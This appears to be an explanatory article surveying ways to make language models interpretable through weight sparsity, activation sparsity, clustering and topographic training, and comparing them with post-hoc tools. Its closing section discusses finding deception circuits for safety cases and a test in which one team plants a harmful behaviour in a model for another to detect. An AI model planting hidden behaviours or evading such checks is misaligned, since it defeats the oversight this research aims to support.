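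In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid the search by switching off one weight at a time in an otherwise intact model and recording where the predictions change. A language model then proposes short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To pass, a rule must account for at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect on the loss, and the places where it doesn't apply may account for at most 25 per cent. The table shows how many nonzero weights had a rule that passed reliably on new text.

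| Model | Share of weights set to zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | about 99% | 15.0 ± 1.7% |
| Drori's sparse model, short stories | about 98% | 9.6 ± 1.1% |
| Drori's ordinary model, short stories | none | 1.5 ± 0.6% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model, general text | none | 0.4 ± 0.3% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and a type of text. Sparsity made reliable rules about six times as common. But at least 85 per cent of the surviving weights in both sparse models had no such rule, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

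### Fewer active neurons

Another way to make a transformer sparse is to limit how many neurons respond at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model of width 256 on simple children's stories. Each perceptron block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations pass on a signal. The connection weights can all be nonzero.

To score a neuron, a language model reads the passages that activate it most, writes a description, and uses the description to guess which of 20 new passages activate it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in the sparse model averaged 0.866, compared with 0.667 in an ordinary model of the same size and 0.605 in a smaller ordinary model with the same loss. One neuron responded to text about loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons reproduced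 at least 95 per cent of the probability the model assigned to its prediction.

Korznikov and colleagues estimate that, in a model that is already sparse, cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss constant. Compared with the ordinary model that had the same loss, the sparse one needed eight times as many perceptron neurons. The computer also has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the top eight, although it can skip most of the work after that. Compute still increases far less than a hundredfold, but the model is tiny, and they trained every version with the same random seed.

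### The superposition objection

BIMT treats neurons as the units to arrange and inspect. Superposition undermines this, because moving neurons around can't separate features that share the same neurons. A module might look tidy in the graph even though each of its neurons represents several unrelated features.

Features can share neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, with weights of (1, 0) from A, (−0.5, 0.87) from B and (−0.5, −0.87) from C. If the next layer uses the same weights to read the features back, A on its own gives a signal of 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C. An activation function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the two false signals. If A and B occur together, both their signals fall to 0.5, but this does little harm when features are rare.

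Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller, ordinary perceptron block to imitate one of their sparse blocks. They found that each neuron in the smaller block combined about 150 of the original neurons.

One reply is that a penalty on weights discourages superposition if the network has neurons to spare. In the example, the absolute values of the shared weights add up to 3.73, while three separate neurons with a weight of 1 each need only 3, so an L1 penalty favours separate neurons. The length penalty does too, unless the third neuron's connection is more than 1.73 times as long as the others. With BIMT's usual row spacing of 0.5, a sideways displacement of just 0.37 brings the connection to that length. A strong preference for short connections could therefore encourage neurons to share features, which would make the network harder to interpret.

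Gao and colleagues give a better reply by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Doubling the width halves the average number of connections per neuron, and in their experiments wider models were both more capable and easier to interpret. They accept that some superposition remains, because in the more complex circuits some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. Much wider models might fix this, or a little sharing might always be useful to a network, in which case people interpreting it would have to work with small groups of neurons. The pairs in Liu and colleagues' transformer could be an early example of such groups.

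### Training for separate clusters

A more direct way to get modules is to reward a network for dividing into groups that don't interact. This doesn't require neuron positions, because the reward depends only on how much the groups influence each other. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that this approach made multi-layer perceptrons easier to divide, with little loss of accuracy.

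Later work gives reason for caution. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) reported that clusters in an image classifier learned different, separate and smaller circuits. Golechha withdrew the paper in July 2025, saying that some of its interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques did not scale well. The first version of its replacement, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), repeated the claim that clusters learn different and smaller circuits. In what appears to be a later version, which also covers the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, Golechha and colleagues find that clustered models have smaller circuits but do not specialise more by task.

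Separation alone could explain the smaller circuits. If every layer splits into four equal groups with no connections between them, each neuron can reach only a quarter of the next layer, so any circuit through that neuron has fewer possible parts. This is true even if the groups don't have different functions. Béna and Goodman also found, in networks with two modules, that structurally separate modules don't necessarily specialize in different functions. So a clustered language model may be easier to search even if its parts don't have functions that a person can name.

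### Maps of similar neurons

Topographic models keep BIMT's idea of giving neurons positions but don't penalise connections for their length. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a language model about the size of the small version of GPT-2, with 12 layers and a width of 784. The outputs of each block lie on a grid of 28 by 28, and a spatial loss encourages neighbours to respond to the same text. For each layer, the spatial loss is

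½(1 − corr(r, d))

where r lists how strongly each pair of neurons correlates and d lists the inverse of the distance between them. The loss is zero if the correlations follow closeness perfectly, and 0.5 if the two are unrelated.

Rathi and colleagues call this smoothness a proxy for wiring length, but it is a loose one. They assign positions at random in every layer, because otherwise the model copies the same pattern from layer to layer. A neuron's strongest connections may therefore lead to the far side of the next layer's grid without penalty. The model also keeps all its connections. The method encourages nearby neurons to respond alike, but it doesn't aim for sparsity or separate modules.

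The map has recognisable regions, including clusters that respond more strongly to verbs or nouns, as parts of the human brain do. The clustering was moderate among individual neurons and became strong only after the researchers blurred the map to imitate a brain scanner. Validation loss rose from 2.966 to 3.075, which means that perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 19.4 to 21.6. The model did slightly worse than the ordinary one on a grammar test and about as well on a broader set of language tasks.

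*TopoNets* (2025) applies another smoothness loss to models including the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. It reports better performance than earlier topographic models at similar levels of smoothness. *Topoformer* (2025) is closer to a wiring constraint because it restricts some connections in the attention layers to nearby neurons. It reports topographic maps in every layer of a BERT-style language model without a significant loss of performance.

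These models show that a network with more than a hundred million parameters can be spatially organized without losing too much performance, which the BIMT experiments could not show. But finding a region that responds to verbs isn't enough to identify a circuit. That also requires knowing what the region receives, what it sends on and whether the model's answers depend on it, all of which are hard to trace in a dense network.

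### The price of explaining an ordinary model

The alternative is to train a normal model, which keeps its full ability, and explain it afterwards. If an ordinary model costs $1 million to train, Gao and colleagues' estimate implies $100 million to $1 billion for a weight-sparse model of the same ability, and every later use costs more too. Explaining a large model afterwards also takes a great deal of compute, but only the people who study the model pay for that, and the model costs no more to use.

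The explanation may be less reliable, though. A sparse autoencoder is a common tool that rewrites a network's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set. A transcoder learns to imitate a whole perceptron block in a similar form. Korznikov and colleagues tested both on their sparse model, where the true features are known because each active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream. They scored how closely the direction of each list matched the nearest feature the tool had found, with 1 for a perfect match. Transcoders averaged 0.709 and autoencoders 0.465, or angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. Both tools had the right number of features and the right number active at once, an advantage that users of ordinary models don't have.

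*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another kind of error. In a small logic problem with a known solution, transcoders that span several layers replaced the network's chain of steps with a sum of single steps. This sum matched the network's behaviour but did not show how the network reached the answer.

Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than the superposition objection suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the computations of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with perceptron neurons as with autoencoder features. Researchers can therefore trace circuits through existing neurons, which reduces the advantage of special training. Some advantage remains, because a short list of neurons is easy to understand only if each neuron has a clear meaning,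 and the ordinary neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' test scored not much better than chance.

As a compromise, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" at every stage that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect. Users would keep running the ordinary model, which takes less compute, and study the sparse one to understand it. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

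For now, the only practical way to interpret large models is to train them normally and explain them afterward. Small sparse models are still worth training because researchers can use them to check interpretability tools against a known answer.

### What a safety use would require

Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and using it in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). Commenting on leogao's 2025 post about the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Nobody has yet traced such goals or principles in a weight-sparse model.

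A safety case would first need evidence that the explanation describes the deployed model and not just its sparse partner. Changing a signal in one model and seeing the expected effect in the other provides some evidence, but the deployed model could also produce the behaviour by a second route that the bridge between them doesn't capture. Investigators would have to disable the supposed circuit in the deployed model and check that the behaviour disappears, even when someone is trying to provoke it.

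The explanation would also have to hold for inputs that weren't used to find it. Drori's pronoun circuits passed on familiar sentences but failed on a slight variation, and a circuit for deception could fail in the same way. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other inputs instead of a fixed average. It also swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully pass this test. Their target probability of 0.86 for the right answer is reasonable for studying how a model closes quotation marks, but a circuit could meet it and still miss a rare dangerous response.

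The bracket experiment is a better model for such work. The researchers used a circuit to predict a specific failure, then produced that failure in the complete model and in ordinary models. A convincing safety test would do the same for a harmful behaviour. One team would plant the behaviour in a model, and another would use only the explanation to predict which inputs trigger it.
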